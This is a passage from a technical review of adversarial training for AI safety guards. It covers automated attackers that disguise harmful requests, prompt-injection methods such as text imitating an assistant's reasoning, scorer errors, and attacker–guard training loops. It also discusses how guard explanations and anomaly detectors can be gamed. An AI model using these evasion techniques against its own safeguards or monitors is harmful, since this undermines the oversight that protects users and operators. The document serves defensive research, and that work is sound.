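Dialogues about staying on topic helped the guard with unfamiliar policies more than either collection did. In these dialogues, an operator's instructions limit which topics the assistant may discuss, and the guard has to judge whether each turn complies. Adding them raised the score on custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893. Most of the gain came from a test in which the policy can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. The dialogues contain no jailbreaks and mostly have nothing to do with harm, but they give the guard practice at reading the rules it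 is given.

People and models created Aegis 2.0 by labelling existing conversations instead of generating examples from rules, so it is not policy-grounded data in the sense used here. None of these studies compares a guard trained on policy-grounded examples with the same guard trained on an equal number of known attacks. A fair test would use the same base model and the same underlying harms for both, then measure recall on held-out attack families and false positives on harmless requests that resemble those attacks. This could take little compute, since each of NVIDIA's training runs took between one and four hours on eight processors.

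## How automated attackers find training examples

An automated attacker rewrites known requests and checks how the guard labels each version, looking for versions the guard gets wrong. Training data written from a policy or collected from past jailbreaks is not selected for the current guard's mistakes. A rewritten request is useful for training if the guard mislabels it, its meaning still matches its label in the training data, and it differs from the examples the attacker has already found. Attackers usually learn to fool the guard quickly, and most of the difficulty is in meeting the other two conditions.

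Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, describe the basic procedure for a small guard that outputs only labels. For each labelled request, an uncensored language model writes eight new versions in a chosen language. In theory, the reward for a version x′ is

r = −ln p(y | x′)

where p(y | x′) is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label y. This is the loss from the adversarial training objective, so the attacker carries out the inner maximization. In practice, the researchers train the attacker by DPO, with versions that the guard mislabels as the better outputs and versions that it labels correctly as the worse ones. Only the mislabelled versions enter the guard's training data.

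The attacker rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it finds both false alarms and misses. It also generates more examples of the kinds the guard gets wrong. English made up 81% of the original examples but only 13% of the first round of synthetic ones, probably because the guard made more mistakes in French, German and Spanish.

The reward does not depend on whether a version keeps the meaning of the original request. Each version inherits the original's label. To keep that label correct, Deng and colleagues rely on filtering and on separate instructions for harmful and harmless requests.

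### Stored disguises and trained attackers

One kind of attacker stores a list of disguises. For each request, a program picks a disguise, has a language model apply it, and tries another if the guard still gives the right label. In *DARWIN*, the list grows over time and the program learns which disguise to try after a failure. Developers can easily keep such a search varied by requiring examples of every disguise. But the search cannot go beyond the list, and the language model doesn't get better at applying the disguises.

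The other way to find training examples is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a scorer that rewards successful attacks. This doesn't require a list of attack templates. The attacker in *CHASE* (2026), for example, trains without seeing any.

A trained attacker can find disguises that its developers did not think of. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker against assistants, mainly on prompt injection. Early in training, it wrote crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it learned to write text that resembled the assistant's reasoning, which the assistant treated as its own. The researchers believe this type of attack was new when their attacker found it, although another group discovered it independently.

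They also compared three attackers that generated training data for an assistant. One was a fixed language model, another was a fixed model that could test and refine its attacks on the assistant, and the third trained alongside the assistant. The assistant that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests. This suggests that training an attacker works better than prompting one, but none of the three searched a stored list, so the comparison did not test whether training works better than searching a good list.

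In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a closer comparison, using a label-only guard for Chinese text. They first had an untrained attacker rewrite each example four times, following written instructions. They then trained the attacker on the guard's mistakes and had it write a new set, which replaced the first. This training treated rewrites as best if the guard mislabelled them and they scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality. The table gives F1 scores for guards of three sizes, in billions of parameters.

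| Guard's training data | 1.7 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| With rewrites from the untrained attacker | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| With rewrites from an attacker trained by standard DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| With rewrites from an attacker trained by adjusted DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The adjusted version of DPO varies how strongly training keeps the attacker close to its original behaviour. At every guard size, the untrained attacker accounts for at least half of the total gain. Training the attacker added four or five points for the two larger guards, but with standard DPO it made the smallest guard worse. Yu and colleagues built the test set with the same pipeline as the original examples, including the same kinds of rewriting, so the scores are weak evidence of how the guards would handle new attack families. The attacker's underlying model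 also assigned the quality scores, with no independent check.

### What the reward measures

An attacker rewarded only for fooling a classifier may stop writing sensible text. *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021) describes a generator that learned to fool a classifier meant to distinguish human from machine dialogue. In the early rounds, the generator often fooled the classifier with ungrammatical replies, and further training could not easily make the generator fluent again. The researchers therefore reset the generator to its original weights before each new round of attacks.

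More recent rewards include a check on meaning. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker gets a bonus if a rewritten request keeps the original's class (harmful or harmless) and a penalty if it doesn't. A question about stealing a tiger could become one about poisoning a tiger and still earn the bonus. The new question would have the right label, so developers could still train a guard on it. But if the guard missed it, they would not know whether the disguise or the unfamiliar harm caused the miss.

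*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that multiplies an attack prompt's score by its faithfulness to the original goal, so a fluent prompt that abandons the goal scores close to zero. Wallace and colleagues give no reward for an invalid attack. They also reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

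All these checks need a scorer, and scorers make mistakes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied such mistakes at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their attacker was a version of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, that someone had modified to refuse less. It trained against financial applications protected by input and output guards. In each of 50 rounds, it wrote 12 attacks on each of four goals. A scorer gave each result a compliance score c between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the attack succeeded, and the reward was

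r = 1 − c

A score below 0.25 counted as a break of the policy. The advantage formula was GRPO's, with 0.1 added to the standard deviation.

A single false score can have a large effect on training. Suppose the application properly refuses all 12 attacks on one goal, but the scorer gives one a c of 0 and the rest a c of 1. The false success gets an advantage of about +2.4 and each of the others about −0.2, so the attacker learns mostly from the misjudged attack.

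Some false successes come from software failures. If the application crashes and returns nothing, a poorly designed scorer might record that the guard failed to block the attack. Liu, Kemik and colleagues assign empty answers and unreadable scores a c of 1, then leave those attacks out of the update.

Other false successes come from attacks that do not do what the task requires. In one task, the attacker had to include a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a text without a detector noticing it. The detector's confidence determined the reward. An attacker could cheat by omitting the number or changing a digit, because the text would then not contain the information the detector was supposed to find. The bank's training already withheld the reward unless the text contained an exact match, but this check can also reject a valid disguise, such as a name written in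 unusual characters.

The researchers therefore tested more flexible checks on 800 cases drawn from the attacker's texts. An earlier check by a language model had accepted 13.5% of the cases that lacked the required information and rejected 11% of those that contained it. Jev, a commercial model built to make decisions instead of writing text, reduced these error rates to 2.5% and 3%.

The scorer, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for policy goals, can also credit an attack for the wrong failure. The researchers give a hypothetical example in which the goal is to get a cake recipe from the application, but the application reveals someone's email address instead. That is a serious failure, but the attack should get no credit because it did not achieve the goal.

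The researchers looked for real cases in which Opus had recorded a break but its own explanation suggested a mismatch with the goal. One of them reviewed 274 of these cases and found that the attack had missed its goal in every one. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%. Some of these rejections may reflect a stricter standard, since Jev also rejected about a third of all the breaks Opus had recorded. The 274 cases were selected because they looked wrong, so they don't show how common such errors are.

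Training a cheaper scorer to imitate Opus might not solve the problem. A small model trained on Opus's labels agreed with Opus on 92.3% of test cases, up from 52.7% before training, but it may have learned to repeat Opus's mistakes. The researchers do not report its results on the 274 cases.

All of these comparisons used recorded attacks. Liu, Kemik and colleagues did not retrain the attacker with a corrected scorer, so they showed that better scorers remove many false successes, but not whether removing them leads to better attacks or a better guard. The clearest danger for a guard is that false successes enter its training data with the wrong label. For example, a text may be marked as a leak although it contains no personal information.

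### Attackers that repeat themselves

Even with accurate scores, a trained attacker tends to repeat what works. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported this when an attacker and a defender train together, and Tava (2026) reproduced it at Microsoft in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava's defender was a small assistant, not a guard. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and a classifier scored each attack 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attacker's instructions included no disguises. After every two GRPO updates to the attacker, one DPO update trained the defender to prefer a refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

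To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. A separate model turned each attack into an embedding. With d_b(u) for the average distance between attacks on goal b after u updates, the measure is

diversity retention = sum over b of d_b(u) / sum over b of d_b(0)

The attacks became less varied during training. On a scale where 1 means as varied as the untrained attacker's attacks, three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates. Meanwhile, the share of goals the attacker reached on its first attempt against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing, such as fiction and thought experiments, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The attacks also grew longer, which explains some of the lost variety. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length,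 the scores were about 0.7.

The defender may learn to refuse most disguises, leaving the attacker with the few that still work. Tava tested this explanation in a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), by repeating the training with the defender frozen so that it could not learn. In a third version, both models trained, but the attacker had half the learning rate. The "most common opening" is the four-word opening that the most attacks share.

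| | Both models train | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening, iterations 21–24 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded, iterations 21–24 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.25–0.35 |

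The attacker lost variety sooner against the frozen defender, so variety can fall even when the defender doesn't change, and a changing defender may delay the fall. Each version was run only once, so this delay is uncertain. The diversity values of the first two versions already differed by 0.16 at the first defender update, although their settings had been identical until then.

Tava suspects that the attacks became less varied because the reward counts only success. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set, so each update favoured a narrower range of attacks than the attacker had written. A small advantage was enough for one kind of attack to dominate. Late in the run where both models trained, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%, yet the attacker had almost stopped writing the others.

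Small advantages can compound quickly. If each update raised the odds of one opening by half, its share would grow from 10% to over 85% in ten updates. Tava did not measure how individual updates changed these probabilities or try a different reward, so this explanation fits the records but is unproven. The advantage might also come from a bias in the classifier that judged success.

A guard trained on such an attacker's output would see mostly one disguise. Suppose 850 of 1,000 new attacks share an opening. The guard can label all 850 correctly by learning that the opening means "unsafe", without identifying the request in any of them. If the other 150 are spread evenly over ten disguises, the guard sees only 15 examples of each. It would seem to stop at least 85% of attacks when tested against the same attacker, even if it had learned nothing about the other disguises.

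In Tava's second study, the defender's training data narrowed along with the attacks, with hypothetical framing rising from 16% to 56% of its attack examples over the first six rounds. But the defender's updates were very short, and it never became good at refusing even these attacks. Tava also did not test it on attacks from other sources. It is reasonable to infer that this narrowing would harm a guard, but these experiments did not measure that harm.

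Removing near-duplicates would probably not fix the problem. Attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences throughout training, so a filter that compares wording would have kept most of them. The bank's attacker had such a filter, but Liu, Kemik and colleagues still warn that one successful tactic can crowd out others.

Training an attacker against several defenders may work better than training it against one. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen assistants, it found attacks specific to each, many of which failed against the others. A developer could do the same with several guards that have different weaknesses. Tava proposes another option, adding a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones, but does not test it.

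## Training loops in which attacker and guard both change

Retraining a guard changes which disguises fool it, so developers repeatedly attack the guard and retrain it. In many of these loops, the attacker also learns between rounds. In two comparisons with matched training budgets, about three quarters of the gain came from training on generated attacks and the rest from letting the attacker change.

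### One round

The loops differ in detail, but a round for a separate guard usually goes like this:

1. The attacker takes a request that people have labelled harmful, such as "How do I steal a tiger from the zoo?", and tries disguises on the current guard until one passes or the attempts run out.
2. It does the same with harmless requests, looking for versions that the guard wrongly flags.
3. Another model or a program discards versions whose correct label has changed.
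4. The guard trains on the rest, often mixed with plain requests or examples from earlier rounds.
5. The attacker updates its list of disguises or its own weights, and the next round starts against the retrained guard.

The adversarial training objective assumes a fixed set S(x) of permitted disguises, which training searches repeatedly. But S(x) grows as the attacker learns new disguises. A low final loss is therefore evidence of robustness only to the disguises the attacker had found by then.

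### Training the guard or the assistant

Some loops, including *MAGIC* (2026), *CHASE* and AdvGRPO, train the assistant instead of a separate guard. According to *DARWIN*, *MAGIC* trains a small attacker to rewrite harmful requests and uses reinforcement learning to update the attacker and the assistant in turn.

An assistant hardened in this way needs no second model to check its traffic. But the protection exists only in that assistant's weights, so an operator that switches assistants has to repeat the training. The training can also make the assistant worse at ordinary tasks. An operator can put a separate guard in front of any assistant, including one whose weights it cannot change. The guard in *DARWIN* reads only requests, so if a disguised request gets past it, the only remaining defense is the assistant's own safety training.

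*DARWIN*'s attacker, which had up to 60 attempts per goal, succeeded on 97% to 100% of goals against three released *MAGIC* assistants, needing between 3 and 12 attempts on average. Against two separate guards, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, it succeeded on over 99% of the goals in one benchmark, in three or four attempts. An attack on a guard counted as a success if the guard labelled a disguised request safe, whether or not an assistant would have answered it, so the guard figures are not comparable with those for *MAGIC*. The *MAGIC* figures also come from a competing paper, *DARWIN*.

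### What a changing attacker adds

The guard in *DARWIN* starts as Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs labels. It trains for 20 rounds, while the attacker's list of disguises grows from 50 to 200. During training, the attacker gets up to 20 attempts to disguise each request. The first version that fools the guard enters the training data, or the last one does if none succeeds. As the guard improves, it will therefore probably already get more of its training examples right.

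The loss adds the −ln p of the correct label y for the disguised version x′ and for the plain request x:

L = −ln p(y | x′) − λ ln p(y | x)

The weight λ is 1 in all the experiments. The second term protects performance on plain requests, which the first term does not measure. If an update raises p from 0.10 to 0.80 on a disguised request but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.60 on the plain one, the first term falls from 2.30 to 0.22 and the second rises from 0.02 to 0.51.

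This loss trains only the guard's safe-or-unsafe verdict. The developers also prompt the guard for a harm category, but they don't train or test it on that category, and it writes no rationale. The results therefore do not show whether a loop like this would improve a guard's reasoning.

Each round uses 25 harmful and 225 harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. Over 20 rounds, that gives the guard only 500 disguised harmful examples, yet its average unsafe recall on nine collections of harmful requests rose from 84.7% to 95.0%. The best competing guard, YuFeng-XGuard, reached 89.0% with its quick verdict. One collection, S-Eval, accounts for about two fifths of the rise, with recall going from 52% to 90%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, recall rose from 80.4% to 95.2%.

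The developers also trained four variants with the same budget and number of examples.

| Training | Average unsafe recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7 |
| Fixed set of attacks, made once by the final attacker | 89.6 |
| New attacks each round, fixed list of 100 disguises | 90.3 |
| New attacks each round, fixed list of 200 disguises | 92.5 |
| Growing list, but no feedback from the current guard | 91.7 |
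| Growing list with feedback (full method) | 95.0 |

Training on fresh attacks against the current guard improved results by about three points over training on a fixed set from an equally large list. Letting the list change with the guard added another two and a half points. A list that grew without feedback did slightly worse than the full list of 200 used from the start, so the gain seems to come from the feedback, not the growth. The comparison does not include false-positive rates.

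Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at Amazon in *AgentPolicyForge*, using a guard for AI agents that is closer to a reasoning-based one. It reads the user's request, a written policy and the agent's proposed action, such as a transfer above a $500 limit. It then outputs the relevant rule, the evidence and one of five responses from "pass" to "block", of which only "block" stops the action.

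The training data comes from a sandbox, a closed software environment that the researchers can reset. An attacking model writes a request, and an agent that has not seen the policy proposes an action. The researchers run that action even if the guard would have blocked it. A program compares the action and the recorded state with the rule, and the researchers discard cases the program cannot decide. This avoids much of the difficulty of labeling rewritten requests, because the label depends on what the agent tried to do, not on whether the disguised request kept its original intent.

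The labels are still imperfect. The guard learned to imitate answers written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. In the released training data, the model's labels differed from the program's on about 6% of the cases that the program could decide, mostly because the program found a violation and the model did not. When Shang and colleagues trained the guard on the program's labels instead, it missed more violations and blocked fewer harmless tasks.

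They ran ten rounds twice, once with a fixed list of 18 attack strategies and once with a list that could grow. The table gives percentages of test tasks. The last two columns show what would happen if "verify" and "modify" also stopped the action.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked | Attacks, strict rule | Harmless tasks, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 14.6 |
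| Ten rounds, fixed list | 10.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Ten rounds, growing list | 8.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

Under the normal rule, the guard trained with the growing list stopped 15 attacks that the fixed-list guard let through, and let through one that the fixed-list guard stopped. In 13 of the 15, the fixed-list guard answered "verify" and the growing-list guard answered "block". Under the strict rule, the advantage disappears. Even the untrained guard then misses only 17 of 535 attacks, one more than the growing-list guard. The loop mostly taught the guard to block violations it could already recognise, which is useful in practice but a more modest gain than learning to recognise new attacks.

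### Attack families left out of training

*DARWIN* tests new attacks more directly. It keeps whole attack families, defined by how an attack works rather than how it is worded, out of both the attacker's list and the guard's training. The test applied 30 disguises from these families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard, and kept only the versions that preserved the request's intent.

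Attack success on this set fell from 54% against the guard saved when the list held 50 disguises to 26% against the guard saved at 200. It was 49% against a guard trained with a fixed list of 50, and 38% against a guard whose list grew without its feedback. This suggests that the greater variety of disguises and the feedback each contributed about half of the improvement over the fixed list.

This is good evidence that a guard can learn something that carries over to other kinds of disguise. But more than a quarter of the attacks still worked, and the test was easy in one respect, because the developers generated the attacks once and did not adjust them to the guard.

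The second test set in *AgentPolicyForge* is less informative on this point because its rules come from the same ten templates as the training rules. Attack success on this set, which uses unfamiliar software settings, fell from 17.1% to 7.9%.

### Harmless requests in disguise

*DARWIN* removes harmless examples from the training to measure how much disguised harmless requests keep a guard from reacting to the disguise itself. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the guard let through. PIQA contains everyday practical questions, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive topics.

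| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8 | 80.0 |
| No disguised harmless requests | 81.5 | 59.0 |
| No harmless requests at all | 58.2 | 25.0 |

When trained without disguised harmless requests, the guard blocked nearly a fifth of everyday, undisguised questions. Unsafe recall rose in both ablations. The developers think this may reflect more cautious filtering rather than better recognition of intent, and the pass rates support this explanation.

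The full method did better than the competing guards on both over-refusal tests, passing 97.6% of XSTest's harmless requests and 80.0% of JBB-Benign, compared with 94.0% and 59.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. Its training favoured this result, because nine tenths of the examples were harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection built to measure over-refusal.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, a balanced training set did not prevent over-refusal. Half of the examples were harmless, including actions the guard had just blocked by mistake, but the share of harmless tasks it blocked still roughly doubled in familiar settings and tripled in unfamiliar ones.

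### Several attackers and several guards

A single attacker and a single guard can settle on one strategy each and stop learning. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, also at Amazon, trained four attackers and four guards together. Each is a small set of extra weights on the same base model, which stays frozen. In a typical update, two guards face the same input, and the advantage of guard i is

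A_i = R_i − mean reward of the other guards on that input

If two guards earn 0.9 and 0.4 on a difficult disguise, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO compares several answers from one guard in the same way. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replace the weakest attacker or guard with a variation on stronger ones, ranking them partly by how much they differ from the others. An operator deploys only one of the four guards.

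Most of the study concerns models that review code, but the researchers also applied the method to jailbreaks. The attackers rewrite harmful prompts, and the guard decides from each prompt alone whether to pass it to an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, which stays fixed during training. The table gives the attack success rate on WildGuard's test set and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests, both in percent.

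| Guard | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Supervised training only | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Loop with one attacker and one guard | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Loop with four of each, rewards compared across inputs | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Loop with four of each, rewards compared on the same input | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Supervised training accounts for most of the drop in attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. The training loop then halved the remaining attack success when it used several attackers and guards, but lowered it by only one percentage point with one of each. A second judge model ranked the guards in the same order. The last step, from 5.9% to 4.6%, is small but statistically significant over 12 training runs (p = 0.041).

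Pahwa and colleagues warn that WildGuard is a released model that did not receive the same training budget, so the gap between 8.9% and 4.6% does not measure the effect of the loop alone. The rates are also hard to compare with those from other studies because they cover all 1,725 test items, including harmless requests, whereas most attack success rates cover only harmful goals.

The fixed test prompts probably also make both guards look safer than they are. During training, the attackers' success rate against WildGuard rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The new guard let through 9.3% of the same prompts, which is far fewer than WildGuard did but twice the new guard's rate on the fixed test.

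### When the attacker reads the refusals

In the loops above, the attacker learns at most whether an attempt worked. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can also read the guard's explanation. The guard, an ordinary language model with fixed weights, checks every action and reply of an AI agent. The loop edits a library of written rules that the guard consults. One learned rule, for example, is to keep rejecting a previously rejected action if it returns in a different form.

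*FORK* trains a guard to give reasons for its refusals that help only the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, and an attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. If the guard refuses without a reason, the attack fails, but the agent also abandons the rent adjustment. If the guard explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker knows what to forge. The guard can instead point out that the user asked to change the payment's amount, not its recipient.

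The table shows results for one agent, with Qwen3-32B as the guard. Each attack had five attempts. The last column is the percentage of legitimate tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| No learned rules, fixed refusal message | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| No learned rules, explains refusals | 39.3 | 60.1 |
| Learned rules, explains refusals | 31.1 | 68.4 |
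| The same, but trained against an attacker that never learns | 35.8 | 64.2 |

Explaining refusals without training raised attack success by nine points. The training loop then lowered it by eight points and let the agent complete more tasks, but it was no more secure than a guard that gives no reasons. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard. The learned rules lowered attack success only from 22.8% to 22.1%, so nearly all the protection came from the guard's original instructions, but the rules raised task completion from 64.0% to 86.1%.

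Man and colleagues report much larger reductions when the comparison is with no guard, from 78.4% to 14.1% on average across three agents. That difference includes the effect of the original instructions, so it does not measure how much the loop added.

The finding about explanations matters for reasoning-based guards in general, because showing users a guard's rationale may help attackers improve their next attempt. Operators can avoid this by keeping the full rationale private, as *FORK* does, and writing a separate message for the user.

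### Levelling off, cycling and forgetting

A loop levels off when further rounds no longer improve the guard. Attack success inside the loop is a poor measure of this, because it stays flat both when the two sides improve together and when neither improves. Pahwa and colleagues distinguished these cases for their code reviewers, which look for planted security flaws, by also testing each side against the other's original version. The attackers' success stayed near 14% against the current reviewer but rose from 19% to 37% against the original one. The reviewer's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on flawed and sound code) against the original attacker rose from 62% to 89%, so both sides were still improving.

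Most of that gain depended on a changing opponent. On unfamiliar software, the reviewer reached 59.3% before the loop, 60.8% after training against a frozen attacker, and 64.8% with the full method. Training failed altogether in 1 of 12 runs with the full method and in 5 of 12 without the pressure to stay different. In the failed runs, the reviewer accepted or rejected nearly everything, or the attacker repeated one strategy. The narrowing that Tava observed in a single attacker is a milder form of the same problem.

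Man and colleagues saved every version of their attacker and guard and tested every attacker against every guard on the 65 pairs of tasks used in training. Averaged over the attackers, attack success was 51.0% for the original guard, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. It stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% for the last two updates, and the researchers chose the guard from the second update. Each attacker update still raised attack success, but by no more than about three pairs. Because these tasks were used in training, the guard could have levelled off earlier or later on new ones.

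In *AgentPolicyForge* the attacker stopped improving. Shang and colleagues tested each proposed strategy in the sandbox before adding it to the list. They added none in the first three rounds, seven in rounds four to eight, and none in the last two. The guard may have become too hard to fool, or the attacking model, whose weights never changed, may have been unable to produce new strategies.

Cycling occurs when each side beats the other's latest version by returning to an earlier one. Suppose there are two attackers and two guards, with these invented attack success rates:

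| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attacker | 20% | 60% |
| Translation attacker | 60% | 20% |

When guard A is in use, the attacker switches from role-play to translation. The developers then retrain the guard, producing guard B, and the attacker switches back to role-play. Each round looks like progress against the latest opponent, but neither side improves overall. Training against an even mixture of the role-play and translation attackers prevents this cycle, because guards A and B each lose to the mixture 40% of the time, and only a guard that handles both disguises can do better.

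*FORK* chooses such mixtures from all its saved versions. With M_ij for the success rate of attacker i against guard j, the attackers' weights x solve

max over x of min over y of xᵀMy

where y gives the weights on the guards. The result is the mixture of attackers that does best against the guards' best reply, and a similar calculation selects the guards. When the researchers trained against only the latest opponent instead, attack success in the test above rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

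The guard's part in a cycle is forgetting, in which a weakness that earlier training had fixed returns. *FORK* may contain an example, since the strongest attacker against the guard's third version was an old one, from the attacker's second update, but with 65 pairs this could be noise. Pahwa and colleagues declined to count such reversals in their own, larger tests because random error alone would produce almost as many as they saw.

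The loop in *DARWIN* keeps old disguises on the attacker's list, so the guard continues to encounter them. Its developers tested each saved attacker against each saved guard and found that later guards resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guards had, rather than forgetting how to resist them. Newer attackers still beat older guards easily. For example, the attacker with 150 disguises succeeded on 84% of goals against the guard from the 50-disguise stage. *AgentPolicyForge* tries to prevent forgetting by mixing saved examples from earlier rounds into each new training set. Both of its ten-round runs did this, so they don't show how much the old examples helped.

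## Updating a guard after a new attack appears

Training loops search for attacks before anyone uses them but never find them all, as *DARWIN*'s results on held-out attack families showed. Developers can also respond quickly after a new attack appears. They detect it, have a language model write variants, retrain the guard on those variants and deploy the new version. This limits the damage only if someone notices the attack early, and each update may do little against the next attack.

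### One example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for this approach. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release, so the researchers measured how fast a defence could recover instead of how long it would resist attack.

One study tested five defences against six kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers, requests nested inside other tasks, and conversations that approach a forbidden topic gradually. The defences were given a few successful examples of each kind. A language model then imitated each example's style while asking for other harmful things, making 1,000 attempts per kind of jailbreak. The best defence fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which outputs only labels, on these imitations and an equal number of harmless requests.

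After the researchers updated the guard using a single example of each kind of attack, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants the guard had not seen, such as a cipher with a different code. When they trained the guard on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated examples.

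The unseen variants were modifications of attacks in the training data, so the test did not cover new attack families. The researchers also generated the test attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated guard. Refusals of ordinary chatbot requests barely rose, but the harmless training examples came from the same collection as those requests. A guard that had started to flag harmless stories or puzzles could still have scored well on this measure.

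Generating variants can also produce wrong labels. In one case, the model was supposed to write a disguised request for a bomb but instead wrote a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. A guard trained on this example as "harmful" learns to block a harmless request.

### Noticing a new attack

Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could identify successful jailbreaks after the assistant had answered them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this step using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a label-only detector on the first month of data, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

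They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for that week's requests. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the detector that was never retrained missed 4.2%. Weekly retraining on correct labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

A detector can train itself this way only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for it to label them correctly. This was likely in the data because the same templates kept recurring. For most of the jailbreaks, the researchers sampled templates from one website day after day, favouring popular ones, and added a new harmful question each time.

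Piet and colleagues expect self-labelling to fail against a completely new technique, so they also built a monitor that does not depend on what a jailbreak looks like. It runs after an assistant gives a harmful answer, so it can only find attacks that have already worked. The monitor replaces the harmful question in the user's prompt with ten others and checks whether the remaining text still gets harmful answers. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, a worse result than the retrained detector's, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed.

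AdaptiveGuard, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built for a toll-road company's customer assistant, looks for unusual inputs instead. It is a very small label-only guard with 137 million parameters. For each input x, it calculates the distance

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

- f(x) is the guard's internal state when it reads x, as a list of numbers.
- μ_c is the average state for training prompts of class c, safe or unsafe.
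- Σ describes how much the states normally vary in each direction, so that a deviation counts for more where variation is rare.

If x is far from both averages, the guard treats it as new and updates a small set of extra weights. In the best setting, "far" means farther than 99% of the training prompts are.

The detector recognised 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, spanning ten kinds, as unusual. Length may have made this easier, because all the ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters long and many jailbreaks are much longer. The guard typically reached its best catch rate on a new kind of attack after two updates, each using one prompt. But every update prompt was harmful, and the tests included no harmless prompts in the same formats, so the guard could have reached that rate by flagging the format, whether or not the request was harmful.

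This kind of detector measures how strange an input is, but harmful content can look ordinary, such as a casual question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on false territorial claims like this one and on dangerous safety advice written in a matter-of-fact tone. Its detector flagged neither, so the guard never updated, and its F1 on the territorial claims was 18.80. For four other threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. These are a competitor's results, though the weakness follows from the design.

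### An update system in production

Ming and colleagues built the SESG system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Since April 2026, Sangfor has used it as the main way to update its commercial guard, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that gives its verdict before its reasoning.

SESG starts an update when Sangfor's security staff confirm one of two kinds of failure. The first is a new disguise, which they learn about from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. The second is a kind of harm that the guard was never trained to recognise. Customers report most of these, but SESG also searches for them by comparing each conversation x with its ten nearest training examples:

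s(x) = average of 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) over the ten nearest x′

Here φ is a semantic embedding. A plainly worded request on an unfamiliar topic can score high because it has no close neighbours in the training data. SESG groups the highest-scoring conversations, and staff review any group of at least 30.

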